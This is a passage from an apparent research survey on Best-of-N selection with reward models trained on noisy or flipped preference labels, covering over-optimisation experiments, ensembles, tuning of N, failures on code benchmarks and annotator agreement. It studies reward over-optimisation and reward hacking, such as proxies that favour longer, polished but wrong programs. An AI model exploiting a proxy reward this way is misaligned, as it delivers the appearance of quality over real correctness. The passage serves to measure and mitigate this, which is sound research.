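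Khalaf and colleagues reused the same base policy, gold model and responses to study the effect of data size. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either no flips or 25% flips. Four random seeds per setting gave 32 proxies. Over-optimisation was stronger with flipped labels and with fewer pairs. Both effects are consistent with flips reducing the number of useful labels. By the rough count given earlier, 10,000 pairs with 25% flips are equivalent to at most 2,500 clean pairs, which is close to Gao's threshold.

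In the same experiment, gold reward fell with some proxies as soon as selection began, which is harder to explain. At N = 2, the selection gain is half the average difference in gold reward between the response the proxy chooses and the one it rejects. A loss at N = 2 therefore means that the proxy tends to prefer the worse response when pairs are weighted by their difference in gold reward. Random flips at 25% should not cause this, because three quarters of the labels are still correct. Khalaf and colleagues do not attribute these cases to the flipped labels. The proxies were small and all their training pairs came from a pool of only 1,000 prompts, so poor generalisation is another possible cause.

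With 25% flips and either 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, the gold reward for some proxies fell or stayed flat at small and medium N, then rose at large N, which is the opposite of over-optimisation. This does not fit the idea that flips only reduce the number of useful labels. On that view, 80,000 pairs with 25% flips should behave like 20,000 clean pairs at best, but some proxies trained on 20,000 clean pairs showed the usual rise and fall in gold reward. With only four seeds per setting, the difference could be chance.

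A late rise also depends on few responses. Khalaf's team had 12,600 responses per prompt, and the response that a proxy ranks highest appears in a fraction N/12,600 of all possible draws of N. That response determines half of its prompt's result at N = 6,300 and all of it at N = 12,600. Averaging over 800 prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.035 standard deviations of gold reward at the largest N. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their winning responses, so a smooth curve can look more certain than it is.

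### Errors that fall mostly on close pairs

In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, BoN still worked when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on noisy labels had 0.6 or 1.7 billion. The full dataset contained 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers drew each noisy label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the two gold scores, so the chance of an error depended strongly on the gap between those scores.

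| Difference in gold reward | Chance that the label favours the worse response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |

Such errors do less harm than the same number of random flips. If the differences in gold reward were normally distributed, the wrong labels would account for about a quarter of the total difference across all pairs, compared with 33.6% for random flips at the same rate. The Bradley–Terry loss also assumes exactly this kind of randomness, so with enough labels on a pair, the fitted margin approaches the true difference in gold reward, whereas random flips shrink the largest margins most. Aouad's noise therefore slows learning without biasing the scores.

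The researchers increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached at any N up to 8,192. The gain kept growing with M despite the wrong labels. A curve based on √(log M), the form that their theory predicts, explained 95.1% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies and 96.3% for the larger ones. With perfect labels, the figures were 99.2% and 98.9%. A curve based on log M fitted the smaller proxies' noisy-label results equally well, so those results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. A curve half as high could also fit equally well, so these percentages don't show how much the noise reduced the gain.

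Recording the highest gain also hides any later decline. Even a useless proxy would tend to show a small positive peak, because the highest of several chance values is usually above zero. The training procedure also updated each proxy once per 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the one with the most received 500. Some of the growth may therefore come from longer training.

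Sun and colleagues varied the error rate directly. Their simulated annotator labelled 40,000 pairs, choosing the better response in each with probability σ(β × difference in gold reward), so errors again fell mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. Six values of β gave error rates from 5% to 38%. The researchers tested the reward models with BoN at N = 500, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from six language models. The study included more than 12,000 runs.

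When fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, Bradley–Terry reward models produced the best selections. As errors increased, the Bradley–Terry models lost more gold reward than a classifier trained to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's confidence that a response won is used as the response's score.

One theoretical reason classifiers might cope better is that they estimate the chance that a response beats a random rival. Ranking responses by this chance gives the same order even when labels are flipped at random or when errors depend only on how close two responses are. But this argument assumes enough data to estimate this chance well. Sun's reward models were also small networks or decision trees that took a language model's numerical summary of each text as input, so the advantage might not carry over to a fully trained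 reward model.

Sun's team also had the annotator compare responses to different prompts. This improved BoN, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Part of the improvement comes from the simulation's design, which makes a wrong label less likely when two responses differ more in quality. A dataset's error rate therefore depends on which pairs the annotators see as well as on how careful they are.

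### Corrupted labels that keep their direction

*Beyond Binary Preferences* shows why a corruption percentage means little without a definition of corruption. Its experiments used human labels with seven grades, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They measured accuracy on RewardBench and did not test BoN.

Replacing half of the labels with random grades lowered accuracy from 84.3% with the original labels to 75.7%. A random grade has a 3-in-7 chance of favouring the wrong response and a 1-in-7 chance of being a tie, so randomising half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. This is very loosely equivalent to a flip rate of 21–25%. The model lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance, similar to what Wu's DeBERTa models lost at a flip rate of 30%.

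In another test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one grade. Accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label, which is 100% corruption by one definition. The flip rate was still zero, because a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference.

### The BoN results side by side

| Experiment | Share of labels flipped | Training pairs | Largest N | Gold curve | Gain over a random pick |
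|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0% | up to 90,000 | 60,000 | Rises, then falls | Positive around the peak |
| Coste and colleagues | 0%, 25% and 35% | 46,000 | 12,500 | Little visible fall at 0%; rises, then falls at 25% | Positive around the peak |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 0% and 25% | 10,000 to 80,000 | 12,600 | Often rises, then falls; some fall at once or dip first | Positive or negative, depending on the proxy |
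| Sun and colleagues | 5% to 38%, mostly close pairs | 40,000 | 500 | Tested at one N | Shrinks as errors increase |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0% and 33.6%, mostly close pairs | 600 to 300,000 | 8,192 | Summarised by its peak | Grows with the number of pairs |
| Wu | 0% to 50% | 160,800 | 64 | Flat at 50% | 0.335 at 0%, about zero at 50% |

The sizes of the gains are not comparable across these experiments because each gold model has its own scale. None of the experiments tested BoN at flip rates between 38% and 50%, where theory predicts that much of the remaining gain disappears. At the tested rates below 50%, selection usually still helped at some N.

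Experiments with similar flip rates differ partly because they use different numbers of labels. At a 25% flip rate, the rough count gives at most 2,500 useful labels for Khalaf's smallest dataset and 11,500 for Coste's. At 30%, it gives 25,700 for Wu's, before allowing for errors already in the human labels. Labels from a gold model start with no such errors, which is another difference between the experiments.

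Coste's and Khalaf's teams trained their proxies for five passes over the data, which gave the proxies repeated chances to memorise flipped labels, while Wu and Aouad's team trained for only one. The proxies built from language models ranged from 3 million to 4 billion parameters. Gao's team found that a base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

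The choice of gold standard may affect the results most. In Wen's experiment, described earlier, changing the judge could determine whether a decline appeared. When a gold model provides the labels, the proxy learns the preferences of another neural network, which are consistent and may be easier to imitate than people's. Such experiments may therefore overstate how well BoN would resist flipped labels with human judges.

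### Combining several reward models

Coste's team tested whether an ensemble of reward models could select better responses than a single one. They trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds, then combined the five scores for each response in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Suppose four proxies give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 9, while all five give another response a score of 2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, but the lower minimum, 1 to 2. It also scores lower under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, at −2.5 to 2. Using the minimum or the variance penalty therefore guards against a single proxy that overrates a response.

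With 44-million-parameter proxies and 25% flips, selection by the mean still over-optimised, but the other two rules showed no decline up to N = 12,500. The ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single proxies when the labels were perfect, and up to about 75% more with 25% flips. These percentages depend on where the zero of the gold scale is, and they grow automatically when the single proxies do badly. Win rates are easier to interpret. They are the share of prompts on which the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single proxy's at N = 12,500.

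| Rule for combining scores | 44 million parameters, no flips | 44 million parameters, 25% flips | 1.3 billion parameters, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Lowest score | 57.1% | 58.3% | 71.2% |
| Mean with variance penalty | 57.2% | 58.2% | 73.8% |

By this measure, flipping labels increased the advantage of ensembles only slightly. The mean did almost as well as the cautious rules when labels were noisy, so most of the benefit came from averaging. Ensembles still helped at a flip rate of 35%.

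Averaging cancels errors that differ between proxies. With five proxies, it reduces the variance of independent errors to a fifth but leaves any error common to all five unchanged. All of Coste's proxies were trained on the same flipped labels. If those labels lead every proxy to make the same mistake, such as preferring long answers, the ensemble will make it too, with little disagreement among its members. At a random flip rate of 50%, no way of combining the proxies could be expected to restore the gain.

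Using the mean or the lowest score across the reward models doesn't require gold scores. The variance penalty needs a weight, which Coste's team chose by checking gold reward, although they found that many values worked about as well. The main drawback is having to train and run several reward models. Four or five gave similar results, while three did noticeably worse.

### Choosing how strongly to select

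Soft Best-of-N weakens the selection without changing the reward model. Khalaf et al. used HedgeTune to choose the selection strength, by adjusting N in ordinary Best-of-N or λ in the soft version with N fixed.

To find the N at which the gold curve stops rising, HedgeTune calculates how a small increase in N changes the weight N·u^(N−1) that BoN gives to position u in the proxy's ranking. The weight changes at the rate

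u^(N−1) · (1 + N log u)

The change is positive above u = e^(−1/N) and negative below it. At N = 10, the dividing line is 0.905, so drawing slightly more responses moves probability from the bottom 90.5% of the ranking to the top 9.5%. HedgeTune multiplies these changes by the gold rewards, adds them up, and searches for the N at which the total is zero, as it is at the peak of the gold curve.

For Soft Best-of-N, HedgeTune searches for the λ at which gold reward and proxy position stop being positively related within a draw, with each response weighted by its chance of selection. This search is harder because, as Khalaf and colleagues note, their guarantee of a single turning point does not cover Soft Best-of-N, and simple estimates can be numerically unstable.

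On the trained proxies, Soft Best-of-N with a suitable λ matched but did not exceed BoN's highest gold reward, then stayed nearly level as N grew, while BoN's gold reward declined. A developer who knows the best N for BoN could get about the same reward with less computation by drawing only that many responses. When selecting by a proxy reduced gold reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks a response at random.

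Khalaf and colleagues also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It has only one setting to choose and closely approximates the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. That trade-off does not include the gold reward, which also rose and then fell under Best-of-Poisson in their experiments.

Unlike an ensemble, HedgeTune needs gold scores. Khalaf's team had 12.6 million, covering 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, because a gold model could produce them automatically. They suggest that an expensive reward model or a language model judge could supply the scores for a one-time calibration.

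The human judgements suggested earlier for measuring the selection gain could also help to choose N. Testing five values of N on 300 prompts would take at most 1,500 judgements, plus some for randomly chosen responses, and would measure the gold reward at each N to within about 0.06 standard deviations.

### Changing how the reward model learns

A more recent repair, from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changes the structure of the reward model. An ordinary reward model adds up thousands of internal features with positive and negative weights, and can easily come to rely on accidental features such as length. Their version describes each response by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by non-negative weights. Training treats both factors and weights as uncertain and favours values near zero,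 so each response activates only a few factors and unhelpful factors lose their influence.

One study compared a new reward model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, training them on 40,000 preference pairs with label noise of 10% to 40%. At 40% noise, the new model's accuracy was up to 16.7% higher than the ordinary model's, and close to what the ordinary model achieved with 10% to 20% noise. Without added noise, a 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model ordered 68.8% of held-out pairs correctly, an ensemble 69.9%, and the new model 74.2%. In a separate best-of-N test, the ordinary model over-optimised as KL divergence increased, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward.

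The new model also depended less on length. Duan and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for theirs. The method needs no gold scores to select a response, but it has an extra setting that controls how strongly training favours values near zero.

The new model may resist noise largely because it learns well from little data. On RewardBench, it did as well with 1,000 training pairs as the ordinary model did with 20,000. By the rough count, 40,000 pairs with 40% random flips are equivalent to at most 1,600 clean pairs, which would still be enough for a model that learns this efficiently. If so, the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao's team found is specific to their models and training method, and the flip rate at which BoN stops helping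 should move closer to one half as reward models learn more from each label.

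## Tests on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked

In most of the experiments so far, one reward model scored the responses that another selected, and the two may have shared errors. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with test suites avoid this problem. The gold reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The random baseline is the share of correct responses, and the selection gain is a change in accuracy.

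These checks can also be wrong, but their errors differ from the reward model's. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a stricter set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A math check can also reject a correct answer because of its format.

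Nearly all the reward models in these tests were trained on ordinary preference data, with no deliberately flipped labels. The results can show whether the failures that theory allows happen with real reward models, but not the flip rate at which BoN fails.

### Code that scored well and failed its tests

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions (MMLU-Pro), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). The responses came from PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task, written by four language models. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they computed the tail excess from the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+.

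| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B reduced accuracy at every N above 1. With InternLM2-7B, BoN at N = 32 returned about 17 fewer correct programs per 100 prompts than a random pick. Eurus-7B improved accuracy slightly at N = 2 but reduced it at larger N. The evidence that InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B reduced accuracy is weaker, because their losses could be due to chance given the number of combinations tested.

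By the formula given earlier, accuracy changes by 2p(1 − p)(q − ½) from N = 1 to N = 2. The results agree with this, since the four models with a pairwise accuracy q below 50% did best at N = 1 and the two above 50% did best at N = 2. The formula also limits Eurus-7B's gain from N = 1 to N = 2 to about 0.02, so its later loss of 0.059 must have left it below the random baseline.

A reward model trained on random labels should, on average, do as well as picking an answer at random. On this task, six reward models trained on real preferences did worse than random selection. Neither size nor a score distribution without apparent heavy tails prevented this, since the six included Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, and Starling-7B, in which Kwa and colleagues had found no sign of heavy tails.

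The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function, and an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks of their own. Gui and colleagues present these differences as descriptions of the failures, not proven causes.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had a positive tail excess for some language models and a negative one for others. A developer who tested a reward model on one language model's programs could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how it would perform on another's.

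The reward models and responses in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and the language models were small or inexpensive even then. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but it does not measure how often current reward models fail on code.

The researchers included a rule that scores responses by verbosity alone, and it had a negative tail excess on all five tasks. Wu's model trained with half the labels flipped also tended to score longer responses higher. If that preference holds among responses to the same prompt, such a model could do worse than chance on checkable tasks, even though it matched chance when judged by a reward model that also favoured length.

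### Scoring answers without their questions

Gui's team also ran a more controlled test on mathematics. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and four reward models scored them. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of 2025, and the fourth was Tulu-3 8B. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline up to N = 256. The same was true on GSM8K.

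The researchers then removed the questions and submitted each answer as if a user had written it. Tulu-3's pairwise accuracy fell from 0.741 to 0.581, and its best N fell from 64 to 4. BoN accuracy fell by 0.060 between N = 4 and N = 256 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.088). The accuracy of the top 1% of answers by score was 0.031 below average, whereas it had been 0.054 above average with the questions included.

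At N = 256, BoN was probably less accurate than picking an answer at random. It returns the highest-scoring of the 256 answers, which is one of the two or three in the top 1%. If that answer is typical of the top 1%, accuracy was about 0.03 below that of a random pick. This is an estimate because Gui and colleagues report the drop from the peak rather than from the random baseline.

The change of format probably contributed to the failure, because removing the questions alone did not reproduce it. When the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, Tulu-3's accuracy was 0.698, its best N was 96, and its top 1% of answers were again better than average. Tulu-3 lost surprisingly little accuracy without the questions, which suggests that it judged many answers by their own text. In the version that failed, the answers it scored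 highest were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the required form.

With the same change of format on GSM8K, Tulu-3 had a slightly lower pairwise accuracy, 0.569, but BoN lost only 0.002 after its peak, which could easily be chance. The results at large N were therefore very different even though the two pairwise accuracies were nearly equal.

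### Predicting where selection will fail

Tail excess measures the part of the ranking that BoN uses at large N, so in theory it should predict failure better than pairwise accuracy. To compare them, Gui and colleagues split each task's prompts in half. They calculated both measures on one half, chose the best N there, and tested on the other half whether limiting N to that value improved on N = 32. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

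The researchers summarised each predictor by its AUC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen case where the limit helped as riskier than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
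| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and pairwise accuracy did about equally well, and the difference between them could be chance. They did similarly because every reward model in the table of code failures that was unreliable at the top of its score range was also close to guessing, or worse, on ordinary pairs. The simulations described earlier showed that a reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still be unreliable at the top, but none of these 65 combinations included one. Eight of the nine positive cases came from a single benchmark, so the comparison also provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

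The spread of scores was not a useful predictor. It can be measured without checking answers for correctness, but it does not show whether the extreme scores belong to right or wrong answers. Both of the successful predictors require checked responses. Tail excess has the practical advantage of showing which values of N are at risk.

The researchers used tail excess to decide when to limit N. If tail excess was negative on one half of the prompts, they used the best N from that half on the other half; otherwise they kept N = 32. Across all 65 combinations, this rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over BoN at N = 32. Nearly all of this gain came from the six failures on code, where accuracy rose by an average of 0.092. Soft Best-of-N, with its strength chosen on the same half of the prompts, gained almost as much on those six, also about 0.092.

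The limit recovered the whole loss for Starling-7B (0.165), InternLM2-7B (0.171) and Nemotron-340B (0.076), but it did so by setting N to 1, which means not using the reward model.

### What accuracy benchmarks measure

Earlier work had already raised doubts about pairwise accuracy as a guide to BoN. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.75 with BoN results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. They used reward models as judges, so their result concerns agreement between reward models, not correctness.

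Their breakdown by subject helps explain how the same reward models could work on mathematics and fail on code. BoN results on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. For BoN on code prompts, accuracy on code pairs was the best predictor, at 0.72, so a single average over subjects can hide a failure in one of them.

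In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models against correct answers. They generated 1,024 answers to each MATH-500 problem and measured how far accuracy under best-of-N selection differed from a perfect selector's accuracy curve. They then examined which simpler tests of a reward model predicted this gap.

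Scores on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench explained only 1% to 3% of the variation between reward models, depending on which language model had written the answers. In each pair, a person wrote the correct solution and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong one. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 407 for solutions that GPT-4o had rewritten step by step. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising style or length without judging the mathematics.

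A much better test compared three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, drawn from various language models. A problem counted as a success only if every correct answer outscored every incorrect one. The success rate explained 84% to 94% of the variation, while the usual measure, the share of correctly ordered pairs, explained 71% to 89% on the same answers. The stricter measure is closer to what BoN requires, because one overrated wrong answer is enough to make BoN select incorrectly.

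The full measurement took more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so a good small test is useful. But Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark purely to match the measured gap, because the designs that matched it most closely did not always best predict results after training.

### Voting among the winners

BoN selects the response with the highest reward-model score. When several responses reach the same final answer, their agreement is further evidence that the answer is correct, but BoN does not use it. The simplest method that does is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer and needs no reward model.

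*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines best-of-N selection with majority voting. The method draws N responses and scores each once. It then repeatedly picks a small random group of m responses from the N, with repeats allowed, and records the final answer of the group's highest-scoring response. After thousands of rounds, it returns the answer recorded most often. The extra rounds add almost no computation because they reuse the same responses and scores.

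The method helps when BoN returns the correct answer more often than any other answer, but not reliably. Suppose that on one problem BoN returns the correct answer 45% of the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time and a second wrong answer 25% of the time. Ordinary BoN is wrong 55% of the time, but its most frequent answer is correct. If a wrong answer is the most frequent, the method returns that answer even more often than ordinary BoN does.

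In 25 of 30 combinations of language model, reward model and benchmark, the method did better than BoN. These are the results on MATH-500 with N = 128:

| Language model | Reward model | BoN | Majority vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ArmoRM | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
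| Llama 3.1 8B | GRM | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |

In five of the six rows, a majority vote without any reward model beat BoN. Adding the reward model's scores to the vote improved it every time, so the scores still contained useful information.

The combination should also do better than BoN when the scores contain no information. With N = 128 and groups of 11, the highest-scoring response in the whole pool wins only about 8% of the rounds, and the result is roughly a vote among 22 responses. If the scores were arbitrary, those would be 22 random responses, and their vote would beat BoN's single random pick wherever the correct answer is the most common one. The gain would come entirely from agreement between answers. Rakhsha and colleagues did not test corrupted reward models, so this remains a prediction.

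Voting needs short final answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays and most programs. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, BoN was already ahead of a majority vote by 1.5 points with only one pairing of models, and the method did no better than BoN with that pairing.

The best selection rule also depends on the task. Iyengar selected among answers by Llama 3.1 70B using a score that combines many judges and reward models. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for picking at random among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, picking the top-scoring answer gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from asking one judge about each answer.

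### Why training tolerates noise that selection does not

Flipped rewards appear much less harmful in reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards to train the language model. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% with accurate rewards. It still reached 72.0% when 40% of the rewards were flipped, but training collapsed when 50% were flipped.

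A hypothetical calculation illustrates how differently BoN would respond. Suppose 5% of the answers to a prompt are correct, and each answer's reward flips independently with probability 0.4.

- Correct answers with a reward of 1 make up 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 of all answers.
- Wrong answers with a reward of 1 make up 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.
- The share of correct answers among those with a reward of 1 is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.38), or about 7.3%.

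Once N is large, some answers are almost certain to have a reward of 1, and BoN chooses among them at random. Accuracy rises from 5% at N = 1 to 6.8% at N = 4, then stays at 7.3% from about N = 10. More samples don't help beyond that because they add correct and wrong answers with a reward of 1 in the same proportion. Iyengar proves the general form of this ceiling. With a flip rate of 50%, the same calculation gives 0.025/0.5 = 5%, the random baseline.

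Training can do better than BoN because it combines many rewards before anyone uses the model. With 40% of rewards flipped, a correct answer has an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. The difference is 0.2 instead of 1, but it still favours correct answers. Each reward slightly changes weights that the model uses on every problem. Over thousands of rewards, the random errors partly cancel while the small consistent difference adds up. BoN makes a separate choice for each prompt, so a single flipped reward can make it pick a wrong answer.

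The comparison isn't exact, because Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, giving all the answers to an affected question the opposite reward. BoN would do far better with these flips than with independent flips for each answer. At large N, it would nearly always choose a correct answer on the 60% of prompts with accurate rewards and a wrong one on the other 40%, for an overall accuracy of about 60%. Although independent flips are worse for BoN, Lv and colleagues consider them milder for training and expect them only to slow learning.

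Selection, too, can average out noise if it can score each answer several times with independent errors. In the example above, taking the majority of nine independent checks per answer would raise the ceiling from 7.3% to about 12.6%, and 101 checks would raise it to about 72%. But a trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so rescoring doesn't help. Different judges may also share mistakes. Iyengar found that using nine calls to randomly chosen language-model judges instead of one added 4.8 points on GPQA at N = 64, but almost nothing on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

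The ceiling of 7.3% also doesn't apply to a reward model trained on labels with 40% flipped. Training averages over many labels, so the model's scores can be far more reliable than any one label. In Wu's experiment, models trained with 30% added flips kept about three quarters of their advantage over chance. The errors that remain in the scores after this averaging make BoN worse, and drawing more responses doesn't change them.

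Part of the noise tolerance that Lv and colleagues observed may come from the language model they chose. When they rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored the answers, the same model still peaked at 70.2%. It apparently already had most of the ability, and training mainly had to bring it out. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise much less well. Data contamination is another possible problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that some reinforcement learning results are unreliable because the model had already seen the test problems.

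Later work treats the question as open. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, disputes the claim that training with checkable rewards is robust to noisy data. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues model when noise only slows such training and when it reverses it. The averages above suggest that, for uniform flips, the boundary is a flip rate of 50%, since the reward favours correct answers below that rate and wrong answers above it.

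Reward errors also did more harm to training when the rewards came from a learned reward model. On open-ended requests, Lv and colleagues compared language models trained with reward models of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. The language model trained at 85% beat the one trained at 75% by a net 4% of comparisons and the one trained at 65% by about 25%. Lower accuracy isn't the only possible reason for the larger gap, because the weakest reward model also gave most responses similar scores, which may have slowed learning. Still, a reward model's errors tend to follow patterns in the text, which a language model can learn during training, so the errors don't necessarily average out.

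## How often real preference labels are wrong, and in what pattern

Best-of-N gains nothing on average when a random half of the labels are flipped. Real preference data have no answer key, so researchers can't count the wrong labels directly and usually infer the error rate from how often two people choose the same response.

### From agreement to an error rate

Assume that every pair has one better response, and that two annotators each pick the wrong one with probability e, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = (1 − e)² + e². This rearranges to

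(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. By the formula, each side was wrong on about 24.5% of pairs. Wu's 50 participants, who judged 20 pairs each, agreed with the HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, which gives an error rate of 32.5% for each side.

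The same labels can't have two error rates, so the assumption of equal error rates must be false for at least one of these comparisons. If 24.5% of the labels are wrong, Wu's participants must have been wrong about 38% of the time.

Wu's own estimate that 10–15% of the labels are wrong is hard to reconcile with either figure. Two annotators with error rates in that range would agree on 74.5% to 82% of pairs. If the labels were that accurate but matched the researchers' choices only 63% of the time, the researchers would have to be wrong on about a third of pairs.

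Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. If annotators never erred on 26% of pairs and guessed on the other 74%, they would agree 63% of the time and err 37% of the time. An agreement rate of 63% is compatible with any error rate from 24.5% to 37%, assuming errors are independent and nobody does worse than guessing on any pair.

A noisy label is also roughly equivalent to (1 − 2e)² clean labels, which can be calculated directly from agreement as 2a − 1. At 63% agreement, the 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF are equivalent to about 41,800 clean ones, and at 56.1% to about 19,600. Both are far above the learning threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao's team found. Agreement on HH-RLHF would have to drop to about 50.6% to reach that threshold. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would reach it at 60%, so a small dataset with ordinary agreement may be much closer to failure than a large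 one.

### Agreement on other datasets

Annotators agree much more often on some questions than on others. For *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 sampled prompts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, perhaps because they did not have to weigh one against the other.

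People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of those who changed their answer may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than to the other response.

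| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
| HH-RLHF labels and Wu's participants | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.7% | 25.9% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 19.2% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 21.3% |
| *TaP* | almost 80% | about 11% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56.0% | 32.7% |
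| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person twice | 68.0% | 20.0% |

The last column is only a guide. The formula assumes two possible answers, for example, while annotators for *TaP* could also declare a tie.

A more direct check compares new labels with ones people have verified. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working without language-model tools reproduced 76% to 81% of the verified labels. If the verified labels were all correct, the annotators' error rate was 19% to 24%.

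Other researchers use a model to look for suspicious labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that it contradicted 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained with those labels reversed improved more than ones trained on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

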